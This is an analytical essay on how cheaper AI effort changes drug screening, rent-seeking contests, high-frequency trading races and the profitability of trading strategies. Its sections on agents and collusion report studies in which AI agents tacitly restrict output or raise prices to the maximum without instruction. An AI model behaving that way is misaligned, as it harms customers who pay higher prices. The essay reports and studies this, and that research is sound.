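If a company's test has a predictive validity of 0.1, screening 100 times as many candidates raises its chance of success from 2.3 to 3.0 percent. Improving the test to 0.2 raises the chance to 4.6 percent. When the test starts at 0.4, an improvement of 0.1 still beats screening ten times as many candidates, but not 100 times as many. This matches Scannell and Bosley's finding that a change of 0.1 in predictive validity often outweighs a tenfold change in the number screened, and sometimes a hundredfold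 one. Screening more candidates matters more when the test is already good and winners are very rare.

The table also suggests that faster screening could make research worse. Suppose a company replaces a slow test at 0.5 with a quick one at 0.4 and screens ten times as many candidates. Its chance of picking a winner falls from 23 to 21 percent, even though its laboratory looks ten times as productive.

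Adding tests doesn't easily make up for weak ones. In one of the paper's examples, a tenth of candidates are winners and each test passes the top-scoring tenth. One test at 0.9 finds a winner for every 14 candidates screened. Two tests at 0.7 need 33 candidates per winner, and three at 0.6 need 70, because each extra test also throws out some winners. A second test helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two tests nearly always agree but the second predicts results in people poorly, adding it can lower the chance that an advanced candidate is a winner.

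### Why weak tests survive

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the best tests fall out of use because they lead to good drugs. Good models of stomach acid, for example, led to safe and effective ulcer drugs, which became cheap generics and left companies little reason to look for more. For diseases where the models are poor, nobody finds a cure, so researchers keep using the same models. The average test in use would then get worse over time even if no single test did.

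*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) compares two periods of antibacterial drug research. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies screened about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets and had less success.

Their cancer example shows that a test can be accurate for some purposes and poor for others. For decades, researchers tested cancer drugs on fast-growing cells. The drugs they found worked well against some rare, fast-growing cancers, including childhood leukemias, but did much less for most patients with slower-growing ones. In hepatitis C, by contrast, drugs that attack the virus directly became practical only after researchers could make the virus's genetic material copy itself reliably in cells.

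These cases make the explanation plausible but don't prove it. The early antibacterial researchers may also have had easier discoveries left to make, although Scannell doubts that this explains much. Measuring a test's predictive validity directly would require giving people a large sample of candidate drugs, including ones that failed the test, which nobody can do. Distinguishing a test with a validity of 0.5 from one with a validity of 0.7 with confidence would take results for hundreds of drugs.

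### What a better test is worth

Drug companies usually value a candidate by multiplying its expected profit by the chance of passing each remaining stage, then subtracting the expected costs. Mellnik and Scannell (2025) point out in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* that this method can't measure the value of a better test, because it counts passing a bad drug the same as passing a good one.

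For example, suppose 10 percent of candidates are good. One trial passes 30 percent of both good and bad candidates. Another passes 84 percent of the good ones and 24 percent of the bad ones, which also comes to 30 percent overall. The share of good candidates stays at 10 percent after the first trial but rises to 28 percent after the second. The standard method gives both trials the same value unless someone adjusts the later odds by hand.

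Mellnik and Scannell's alternative tracks the result of a test, what the test would have shown without measurement error, and the drug's real potential to succeed. They link four such tests into a pipeline, from animal studies to approval, with pass rates similar to the industry's. A candidate starts with about a 5 percent chance of being good enough to earn a positive return. If it passes every stage, the chance rises to 38 percent. By their figures, the pipeline also rejects about 40 percent of the good candidates. If the tests had no predictive validity, candidates could pass just as often, but those approved would still have only about a 5 percent chance of being good enough.

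The value of a better test depends on the size of the market. Raising a drug's final chance of success by one percentage point is worth $10 million if success would be worth $1 billion, and $100 million if it would be worth $10 billion. Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the combined accuracy of all the work before human trials from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug entering Phase I. The exact amount is uncertain because the estimate comes from a model of a typical large company's pipeline.

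Whether the gains from accuracy keep growing depends on how many candidates a test passes. In the first column of the earlier table, each step of 0.1 adds more than the last, up to about 0.9. But in one of Mellnik and Scannell's examples, going from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the chance of a positive return by 18 percent of its previous level, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it by only 1.5 percent. Their trial passes 39 percent of candidates, and a test that lenient can raise the share of winners at most about 2.6-fold, however accurate it is. As with venture investors, accuracy helps most when money is short and candidates are plentiful.

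Companies don't invest heavily in better tests, despite their value, partly because competitors can share the benefit. A company can patent a molecule much more easily than it can protect what it learns from a good test. In Lubroth's interview, Scannell recalls cancer researchers who knew their models were poor but saw little point in paying for better ones, because once they published early trial results, rivals could learn the target and make their own drugs against it.

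### What AI has changed so far

AI-designed drugs do well in Phase I trials but, so far, no better than other drugs in Phase II. A 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues followed drugs from companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 drugs in that study succeeded in Phase I, and 4 of 10 in Phase II. The Phase I success rate is well above the typical 40 to 65 percent. With only ten drugs in Phase II, a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent would fit the data.

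Newer figures look similar. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares AI-assisted drugs from small companies with other drugs from similar companies. The AI-assisted drugs succeeded in Phase I 75 percent of the time, a much higher rate than the others, and did about as well as the others in Phase II. Too few had finished Phase III to compare, and success rates across the industry hadn't changed.

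A likely explanation is that the two phases test different things. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including its safety and how the body absorbs it, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules, but there is little sign yet that it is better at choosing targets. Even the Phase I advantage may partly reflect the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI projects work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

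A better Phase I rate would still be valuable if it were real. Raising it from 47 to 75 percent, with the other rates in the first table unchanged, would raise the chance of approval from 6.7 to 10.6 percent. Raising the Phase II rate from 28 to 45 percent would do the same.

The best-known efficacy result is for rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. AI helped find its target and design the molecule, so its trials test both abilities. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a trial of 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost an average of 20. This is encouraging, but each of the trial's four groups had fewer than twenty patients, so a Phase III trial will be a much stronger test.

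In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill designed with computational methods, had beaten placebo in two Phase III trials. An approved psoriasis drug already acted on the same protein, so the trials were more a test of the molecule's design than of the choice of target. As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

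Human genetics is a more established way to choose targets. If people born with a weaker version of a protein rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may also prevent the disease. Scannell and colleagues cite research finding that projects with genetic support are about twice as likely to succeed. The genetic evidence is strongest when a single gene causes a condition that closely resembles the disease the company wants to treat. Large studies that link many common genetic variants to a disease predict success less well.

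AI could also improve the tests, for instance by learning from human tissue and patient records instead of mice. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that start with realistic biology and use AI to get more out of it. But he warns that feeding AI data from poor models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second."

### Better drugs or more candidates

As in other searches for a single best result, each extra candidate adds less than the last, even when a drug's value is convex in its quality. Suppose each standard deviation of true quality doubles a drug's value, and a company develops whichever candidate scores highest on a test. Screening 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the expected value of the chosen drug by about 20 percent if the test's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with true quality, and by about 74 percent if the correlation is 0.6. Improving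 the test from 0.2 to 0.6 while still screening 100 candidates raises the expected value by about 88 percent.

An AI agent that keeps searching for molecules with higher scores on a weak test would therefore add little, and the highest scores may reflect the test's errors more than the drug's quality. The company would gain more from an agent that can tell which targets matter in people, or design an experiment to find out. It is harder to say how much to spend on this, because nobody knows what it costs to raise predictive validity by 0.1. A better test may take one clever experiment for some diseases and decades of basic biology for others.

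## What happens to the prize when every contestant has the same AI

If every drug company had a more accurate test, more drugs would work and every company could earn more. But when companies compete for a single contract, only one can win, however good the bids are. If all the bidders start using the same AI, none of them gains an advantage, but they still have to pay for their bids. How much of the contract's value they spend on bidding depends on how spending affects each bidder's chance of winning.

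### The Tullock contest

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model in 1980, in which a contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. It works like a lottery with effort as the tickets. Suppose two companies compete for a contract worth V, and each unit of effort costs c. If they put in efforts x and y, the first company's expected profit is

V·x/(x + y) − cx.

More effort pays until one more unit adds only as much expected income as it costs:

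V·y/(x + y)² = c.

Identical companies choose the same effort, so x = y and each spends cx = V/4. For a contract worth $100 million, each spends $25 million, wins half the time and expects a profit of $25 million. Together they spend half the value of the prize. Economists call the prize a "rent" and this loss "rent dissipation".

*The theory of contests*, a survey by Corchón, gives the formula for n identical rivals competing for a prize worth V. Each spends (n − 1)V/n², so together they spend (n − 1)V/n. Three rivals spend about $67 million on the $100 million contract. Ten spend $90 million, and each can expect a profit of $1 million.

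Suppose AI cuts the cost of effort to a tenth for everyone. The cost of effort, c, doesn't appear in the formula for total spending, so two companies still spend $50 million between them, but that money buys ten times as much effort. The bids become longer and more polished, but each company still wins half the time and earns no more than before.

### When only one side has the AI

If only company A has the AI, its effort costs a tenth as much as company B's. Each company again adds effort until another unit would cost more than it adds to expected winnings. The two companies end up spending the same amount, but A gets ten times as much effort for it, so A wins 10 times in 11.

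| Who has the AI | Spending by each company | A's chance of winning | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $25 million | 50% | $25 million | $25 million |
| Only A | $8.3 million | 91% | $82.6 million | $0.8 million |
| Both | $25 million | 50% | $25 million | $25 million |

Before subtracting the price of the AI, each company's profit is 0.25V at parity. When A has the advantage, its profit rises to about 0.83V and B's falls below 0.01V. If the AI costs less than about $24 million, each company does better by buying it, whatever the other does. At a price of $20 million, both buy it, and each company's profit falls from $25 million to $5 million. Both would be better off if the AI didn't exist, but if only one company refuses to buy it, that company's profit is less than $1 million.

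Demand for better AI can be this strong even when the payoff isn't convex. If A's AI gives it *a* times as much effort per dollar as B gets, A's expected profit is V·*a*²/(1 + *a*)². This profit is convex in *a* only when *a* is below one half, where A is far behind. Between close rivals, it is steep but concave. Going from equal efficiency to twice B's adds $19 million to A's profit, and going from twice to three times B's adds $12 million.

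Restraint costs a company much less when it limits how hard its agent works than when it limits how capable the agent is. Suppose both companies have the AI, and A tells its agent to stop after spending $12.5 million, half the usual amount. If B learns of the limit, its best choice is to spend about $23 million. A then expects a profit of about $23 million, $2 million less than without the limit, while B's expected profit rises by $17 million. If both companies accepted the limit, each would expect a profit of $37.5 million, but either could then gain about $4 million by breaking it alone.

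A company also shouldn't want an agent that maximizes its chance of winning, because the agent would overspend. Against a rival that spends $25 million, if A raises its spending from $25 million to $50 million, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 67 percent, but its expected profit falls from $25 million to under $17 million.

### When the highest spender always wins

Luck plays a large part in who wins a Tullock contest. In an all-pay auction, the highest spender wins for certain and the losers don't get their money back. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) note in *The all-pay-auction with complete information* that economists use this type of auction to model research races, political contests and competition for promotions.

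Two identical companies in such an auction each have to vary their spending unpredictably. If B always spends $40 million on a $100 million prize, A can win by spending slightly more. If B always spends $100 million, A should spend nothing, and B has then paid far more than it needed to. Suppose instead that B picks an amount at random between zero and $100 million. If A spends $30 million, it has a 30 percent chance of winning $100 million, so on average it breaks even. The same is true of any other amount up to $100 million. When both companies choose at random in this way, they spend an average of $50 million each, so their combined spending equals the value of the prize on average. In half of all such contests, they spend more than the prize is worth.

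A small lead changes this. If A's effort costs 10 percent less than B's, A can spend $90 million to match the most effort B would ever make, so A can expect a profit of $10 million while B still expects nothing. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* explains that when one contestant values the prize more than all the others, only that contestant can expect a profit. The same holds for a contestant with lower costs. Better AI therefore adds nothing to a company's expected profit until the company catches up with the leader, and improvements beyond that point increase it.

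The cost of restraint also depends on whether a company's AI is better than its rival's. A leader that switches to a weaker AI loses all the profit it was earning, while a company whose AI only matches its rival's loses no expected profit, because it had none.

Companies that use AI to find a design or a molecule pay for each attempt without knowing how good the result will be. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models rivals who pay for each attempt and compete for a fixed prize with the best result they find. If the number of attempts is unlimited, total spending equals the prize, whatever each attempt costs. Suppose two companies compete for $1 million and an attempt costs $100. Each keeps searching until it finds a result in the top 1 in 5,000, which takes 5,000 attempts and $500,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $10, each searches until it finds a result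 in the top 1 in 50,000 and still spends $500,000 on average.

In this model, the best strategy is to accept the first result above a threshold, so each company wants a satisficing agent. Competition and the cost of an attempt determine how high the threshold should be. Under the model's assumptions, a better result earns nothing beyond the prize, which isn't true of a new drug.

### Why rivals rarely spend the whole prize

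How much of the prize companies spend competing for it depends partly on how much luck matters. In a more general version of Tullock's contest, a company that spends x against a rival's y wins with probability xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). A higher r makes spending matter more and luck matter less. As long as r is no more than 2, two identical companies together spend rV/2, where V is the value of the prize. They spend a quarter of the prize at r = 0.5 and all of it at r = 2.

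Unequal ability also reduces spending. In the example where only A had the AI, the two companies spent less than $17 million between them, compared with $50 million when they were equally matched. A weak company may not compete at all. Corchón's formula for unequal rivals implies that a third company facing two equal leaders should stay out if its effort costs at least twice as much as theirs. A moderate gap in AI quality could therefore leave a market with fewer competitors, and those remaining would spend a smaller share of the prize's value on competing for it.

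An early lead has a similar effect in contests that take several rounds. According to *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026), a lucky early win can make an even contest lopsided, and total spending never quite reaches the value of the prize. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, companies also keep some profit when each can make only a fixed number of search attempts.

### AI agents against one another

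These models support a broader argument that identical agents will erode one another's gains. If every investor asks the same AI for the most profitable project, the agents will reach similar conclusions and bid up the price of the same land, chips and companies. Any unusual profit would then go to investors with something the others can't copy, such as private data, or to the company that sells the AI. Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask in *An Economy of AI Agents* whether similar congestion could erase the gains when AI makes it easier to search for a partner or a deal.

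There is little direct evidence. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) found no published study that compared AI models with people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. Experiments on bargaining and pricing come closest.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Sales by Opus to Haiku averaged $24.18, and sales between two Opus agents averaged $18.63, though some of that gap may come from differences in what they sold. People rated deals by the two models as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice their disadvantage.

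When two sides bargain over price, a better agent on one side mostly takes money from the other, and better agents on both sides should roughly cancel out. But better agents can also make deals more valuable. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over supply contracts. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. The strongest models also achieved 98.9 percent of the possible joint gains, compared with 91.0 percent for the weakest.

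Identical agents didn't always split those gains evenly. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's share averaged 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models. The more capable model didn't always get the better deal, either. Among OpenAI's models, giving the buyer a weaker model lowered the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 percent, but Qwen's most capable model was the worst seller against other companies' models.

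The agents' instructions mattered more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu attributed 90 percent of the variation they could explain in the split to how patient the prompts told the two agents to be. This gives each side a reason to choose an agent that holds out for more. Hadfield and Koh warn that such choices could become a race to the bottom, in which tougher and tougher agents destroy the gains they are bargaining over.

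Agents can also protect their profits by not competing with each other. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), two agents running the now outdated GPT-4 repeatedly chose how much to produce. Without being told to collude, they restricted output and usually earned more than they would have in a competitive equilibrium. In one matchup from *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), an AI agent copied the price of a rival that followed a simple rule. By round 21, both were charging the highest price allowed, and they stayed there. The argument that identical agents erode each other's profits therefore depends on the agents competing. When they don't, their customers pay for the profits through higher prices.

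### Private gains and social value

A contest that earns the contestants nothing can still benefit everyone else. Suppose two companies spend a total of $50 million competing for a contract, and their work produces $10 million of benefits for other people, such as designs that others can use. The contest costs society $40 million more than it produces. If AI makes effort ten times cheaper and the benefits grow in proportion to effort, the same spending produces $100 million of benefits. The contest then produces $50 million more than it costs, even though the companies' profits haven't changed.

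Traders who compete to find information make prices more accurate, and researchers who compete to find software flaws make software safer. In other contests, such as a race to react to public news a millisecond sooner or a lawsuit over who owns a piece of land, winning mostly moves wealth from one party to another. Extra effort can also do harm, for instance by making a court read ten times as many pages. Corchón concludes that a planner would stop many contests that produce nothing useful, such as fights over monopoly rights, but might subsidize contests in research.

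A contest with low spending can still be wasteful, because the contestant who values the prize less may win. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) counts this as a separate loss. Suppose a license is worth $100 million to A and $50 million to B, and their effort costs the same. In a Tullock contest they spend $33 million in total, compared with $50 million if both valued the license at $100 million. But B wins a third of the time, which wastes another $17 million on average and brings the total loss to $50 million as well. If A can buy the license from B afterward, that second loss disappears, although the chance to resell can also make the companies spend more on the contest.

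Competition in academic publishing is useful when it produces better research, but wasteful when authors only polish their papers to beat others. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models a journal that accepts a fixed share of papers, so polishing one paper improves its chances only at the expense of others. In the model, once AI can write plausible reviews, some reviewers stop reading carefully, so polish matters less and authors waste less effort on it. This leaves authors better off, but the journal learns less about which papers are good. Hakobyan recommends that journals check for AI-written reviews and accept more papers, since stricter selection would only intensify the competition over polish.

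## Trading: speed races and vanishing strategies

A trader can make money by reacting first to public news or by forecasting prices better than other people do. In the race to react, only the order of arrival counts. Forecasting rewards accuracy itself, but a good forecast earns less as more traders make it.

### The race for a stale price

A futures contract on the S&P 500 index trades in Chicago, and a fund that holds the index's stocks trades in New York. Suppose a dealer in New York offers to sell shares of the fund at $500. The futures price then jumps in Chicago, so each share is now worth $500.10. The dealer's offer is out of date, or "stale", and the dealer rushes to cancel it while other traders rush to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. The buyer whose message arrives first gains 10 cents a share at the dealer's expense, unless the dealer's cancellation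 arrives before it. Economists call this way of profiting from stale offers latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives.

A firm that is a millionth of a second faster than its rivals wins the whole 10 cents, the same amount it would win with a longer lead. Trading firms have therefore spent heavily on microwave links between cities, undersea cables and equipment on rooftops next to exchanges, all to be slightly faster than one another.

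Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied how traders profit from brief price gaps between Chicago and New York. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the gaps stayed just as profitable. Faster reactions close a gap sooner, but its size depends on how far the price in Chicago has moved. Competition can't remove the profit either, because even if every trader sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment, the exchange has to handle someone's message first.

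### Counting the losers

These races used to be hard to measure because ordinary exchange data record only orders that take effect, which leaves out the traders who came too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Their data contain 2.2 billion messages, covering 350 of the largest UK companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The study counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same quote at almost the same moment and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

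| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Races per stock, 100 largest companies | 537 a day, about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) |
| Share of trading volume, 100 largest companies | 22% |
| Profit in an average race | About £2 |
| Top six firms' share of all wins | 82% |
| Top six firms' share of all losses | 87% |

When the fastest firms lose a race, they usually lose to one another, and chance decides some races. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Winning doesn't guarantee a profit either, since in about a fifth of races the price had moved against the winner one second later.

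NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021) reports about 71,000 races a day. At £2 per race, that comes to roughly £140,000 a day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure could be as low as $2.3 billion or as high as $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must arrive to count as a race. It is a rough extrapolation from nine weeks on one exchange, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures.

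Dealers recover their losses by charging everyone slightly more to trade, about £53 on every £1 million that investors trade outside races. Ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by about 17 percent.

A language model is far too slow to compete in these races itself, but it could help engineers design faster chips and software. If every firm had that help, they would all react sooner and still compete for the same $5 billion, as in the contests of the previous section.

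### Why batch auctions haven't ended the race

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price, instead of handling them one at a time. A trader who is 5 microseconds faster would then gain from speed only if the news arrived so late that the faster trader could get an order in before the auction and the slower one couldn't. That would happen about once in 20,000 times. The rest of the time, several traders would see the stale quote before the auction and have to outbid one another for it, which would push the price toward its new value.

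Exchanges have tried related ideas, with mixed results. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes European venues that hold periodic auctions alongside ordinary trading. The European regulator found that 99.9 percent of the orders in these auctions took their prices from other markets, so the auctions depended on the continuous trading they were meant to improve. The US exchange IEX keeps continuous trading but delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds.

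Taiwan's stock exchange did the opposite, switching in 2020 from its long-standing batch auctions to continuous trading. Small and medium-sized stocks became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, but faster traders took more of the gains and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. Aldridge concludes that batching replaces the harm from the speed race with another harm, slower price discovery. However, Taiwan's experience is weak evidence about the original proposal, because by 2014 its auctions were five seconds apart, 50 times the tenth of a second in the proposal.

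Exchanges also have a financial reason to keep the race going. In a talk described by the investment firm a16z crypto, Budish explained that they make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees. An exchange that made speed worthless would lose some of that income.

### How forecasts lose their value

A strategy's alpha is the return it earns beyond what its risks would explain. If a fund earns 11 percent while equally risky stocks rise 8 percent, its alpha is 3 percentage points. Alpha decay is the shrinking of that return over time, usually because other traders find the same pattern and trade on it.

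Academic journals provide a natural test of whether a trading pattern stays profitable once it is widely known, because everyone can read about it at the same time. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 variables that published studies had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the period each original study covered, returns were 26 percent lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication.

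Some of the first drop came from patterns that were partly flukes. McLean and Pontiff attribute the rest to traders who had read the research. That explanation fits the findings that patterns with the highest original returns lost the most and that returns held up better among stocks that are risky or expensive to trade.

A fund therefore has to keep finding new patterns to maintain its profits. If an agent found one good strategy and permanently stopped searching, its earnings would fade. But a satisficing agent could start searching again whenever returns dropped below its threshold, so the decay of strategies alone doesn't require an agent that never stops searching.

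### Why a good strategy can't take unlimited money

Large trades move prices against the trader. Suppose a trader expects a stock to rise by 1 percent, and each $1 million the trader buys raises the average price paid by 0.1 percent. The table shows the expected profit, and what it would be if the expected rise were 2 percent.

| Amount bought | Profit if the forecast gain is 1% | Profit if the forecast gain is 2% |
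|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $9,000 | $19,000 |
| $3 million | $21,000 | $51,000 |
| $5 million | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| $7 million | $21,000 | $91,000 |
| $10 million | $0 | $100,000 |

Each extra $1 million traded adds less profit than the one before, and beyond $5 million in the first case it reduces profit. Profit is therefore concave in the amount traded, but it is convex in the size of the gain the trader finds, because a larger gain also lets the trader buy more before the price catches up. As with the manager whose team grows with the quality of their ideas, doubling the gain quadruples the best possible profit, here from $25,000 to $100,000. The payoff to research spending may still not be convex if each further improvement in the forecast costs more than the last.

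Trading costs make small improvements in accuracy more valuable. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, said the firm was right 50.75 percent of the time. If each trade wins or loses the same amount, this accuracy produces an average gain of 1.5 percent of the stake. If costs took 1 percent of the stake, 0.5 percent would be left. Being right 51.5 percent of the time would leave 2 percent, four times as much.

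The same arithmetic shows how competition reduces the profit from a forecast. If two traders expect the 1 percent gain and each buys the most profitable amount given what the other buys, each earns about $11,100, compared with $25,000 for one trader alone. If ten traders expect it, each earns about $830, and together they earn a third of what one would have, with most of the gain going to whoever sells them the stock.

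In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, Berk and Green (2004) used capacity limits to explain why funds with good records rarely keep beating the market. Suppose a $1 billion fund beats the index by 3 percent a year before its 1 percent fee, and each further $1 billion lowers that margin by one percentage point. Investors see the good results and add money until the fund holds $3 billion. The margin then only covers the fee, so investors earn no more than they would from the index, even though the manager is as skilled as before. The manager's fees have grown from $10 million to $30 million a year.

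Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model goes wrong when gains or losses push a fund away from its best size. He offers an alternative in which investors learn over time whether managers have the skill they claim. His objection doesn't affect the point that a strategy earns less per dollar as it grows.

Renaissance's Medallion fund avoided that outcome by turning money away. It averaged 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. Its founder, Jim Simons, believed that its algorithms would stop working if the fund grew too large. Fortune (2024) reports that Medallion stopped accepting new money from clients in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005 and paid out its profits every year.

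After fees, Medallion earned almost 40 percent a year from 1988 through 2023. Compounding at 39 percent a year, $100 million would have grown to about $14 trillion over those 36 years, more than any trading strategy could have invested. In 2020 Medallion gained 76 percent, while one of the firm's funds for outsiders lost about a third of its value, as Institutional Investor reported. The difference in size may explain part of that gap, but the funds may also have used different strategies.

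### What language models have earned

Language models can forecast stock returns, but much of the evidence ignores trading costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested AI systems' trades in live markets, in simulations or on historical data. Only 47 reported explicit transaction costs.

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked GPT-4 whether headlines were good or bad news for each company. Buying the stocks with good news and betting against those with bad news earned 0.34 percent a day before costs. If the trader replaced every position daily, costs of 0.085 percent per trade would consume the entire return, because the trader would pay them four times a day, to open and close positions on both the good-news and bad-news sides. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as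 market makers, could profit.

A better model made a large difference. The strategies' Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above a safe investment by how much returns fluctuate, was 2.97 for GPT-4, 1.66 for GPT-3.5, and below zero for most of the simplest models.

The GPT-4 strategy also weakened. Its Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that traders' growing use of language models contributed. That can't explain the first part of the decline, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) found a similar steady decline from early 2023 to early 2025 for strategies built on a different kind of model, which forecasts from past numbers. The release of two well-known models of that kind caused no sudden drop, so the link between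 adoption and declining performance is plausible but unproven.

In the theoretical model in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a trading pattern loses half its value sooner as more investors use AI, provided that their systems pick up similar signals. Tang (2025) observes in *AlphaAgent* that language models do tend to propose similar signals because they rely on existing knowledge. To counter this, Tang built a system that rewards originality.

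The best recent result comes from *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026). Every trading day from April 2025, an AI agent searched the web and scored about 1,000 of the largest US companies. The 20 top-scoring stocks had an alpha of 0.184 percent a day, and trading costs would have taken less than a tenth of it. Over nine months they gained about 50 percent, compared with 26 percent for the index. The predictions came before the returns, so the returns can't have been in the model's training data. But nine months is a short period, and the results are consistent with a true alpha anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.33 percent a day.

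The edge also shrank quickly when Chen and Pu included stocks below the top 20. An investor with more money would therefore have to either buy more of the same 20 stocks, which would move their prices, or accept weaker forecasts.

Agents that run their own accounts have done much worse. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) tracked two groups of agents trading cryptocurrencies and related contracts. In the first, people gave 3,505 agents real money for 21 days, and only 16 percent of the accounts finished with a profit. The second group had more than 500 agents, most of them trading with pretend money at live prices. They made money on 41 percent of their trades, compared with 50 percent for a similar group of human amateurs, and as a group would have lost money even without fees.

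Poor risk management caused much of the loss. The agents typically borrowed to trade at five times their own stake, whether the market was calm or volatile. The exchange forcibly closed about 3 percent of positions, and those accounted for 74 percent of gross losses. A simple fixed rule for when to take profits and cut losses would have added 0.39 percent per position.

Barton and colleagues also gave leading models 416 situations from the record and found no reliable difference in the quality of their decisions. Prices swing so much that a real difference could easily go undetected in 416 cases. Still, someone running agents like these would have had better reason to pay for sensible limits than for a stronger model.

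### Whether trading algorithms collude

Traders with the same forecast could also protect their profits by buying less. In the earlier example, two competing traders each buy $3.3 million of stock and earn about $11,100. If each bought only $2.5 million, each would earn $12,500. But either could then earn about $14,100 by buying $3.75 million, leaving the other with $9,400, so the restraint lasts only if something discourages them from buying more.

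Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that learn by trial and error which trades pay best. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition. When prices revealed a lot about what others had done, the programs stayed cautious until a large price move, then traded aggressively, which punished cheating. When random trading made prices noisier, the programs became cautious through a mistake in learning. After a large trade lost money through bad luck, a program stopped trying that trade and never found out that it was usually profitable.

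In both cases, prices became less accurate and markets became harder to trade in. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the finance writer Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion" because the study itself rules out any agreement or intent.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether cheating brings punishment. They copied a running simulated market, forced one program in the copy to trade harder for one round, and compared its rival's behavior in the two versions. In their main trading market, programs like those of Dou and colleagues closed 86 percent of the gap between competitive trading and a perfect cartel. Yet the rival never reacted to cheating, and cheating was profitable. With less noise, the rival did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. In a separate price-setting game, the same kind of program did punish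 cheating.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. Some other language models traded as cautiously as a cartel, but mostly because they followed fixed rules that ignored market conditions. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models settle at the competitive price less well than markets of people, so a price far from the competitive one isn't by itself evidence of collusion.

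High profits that depend on a learning mistake are fragile. In the example with two traders, an agent that kept testing larger trades would soon find that cheating earns an extra $1,600. Its rival would then do better by making larger trades too, and both traders' profits would fall back toward $11,100.

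## Litigation: spending to outdo the other side

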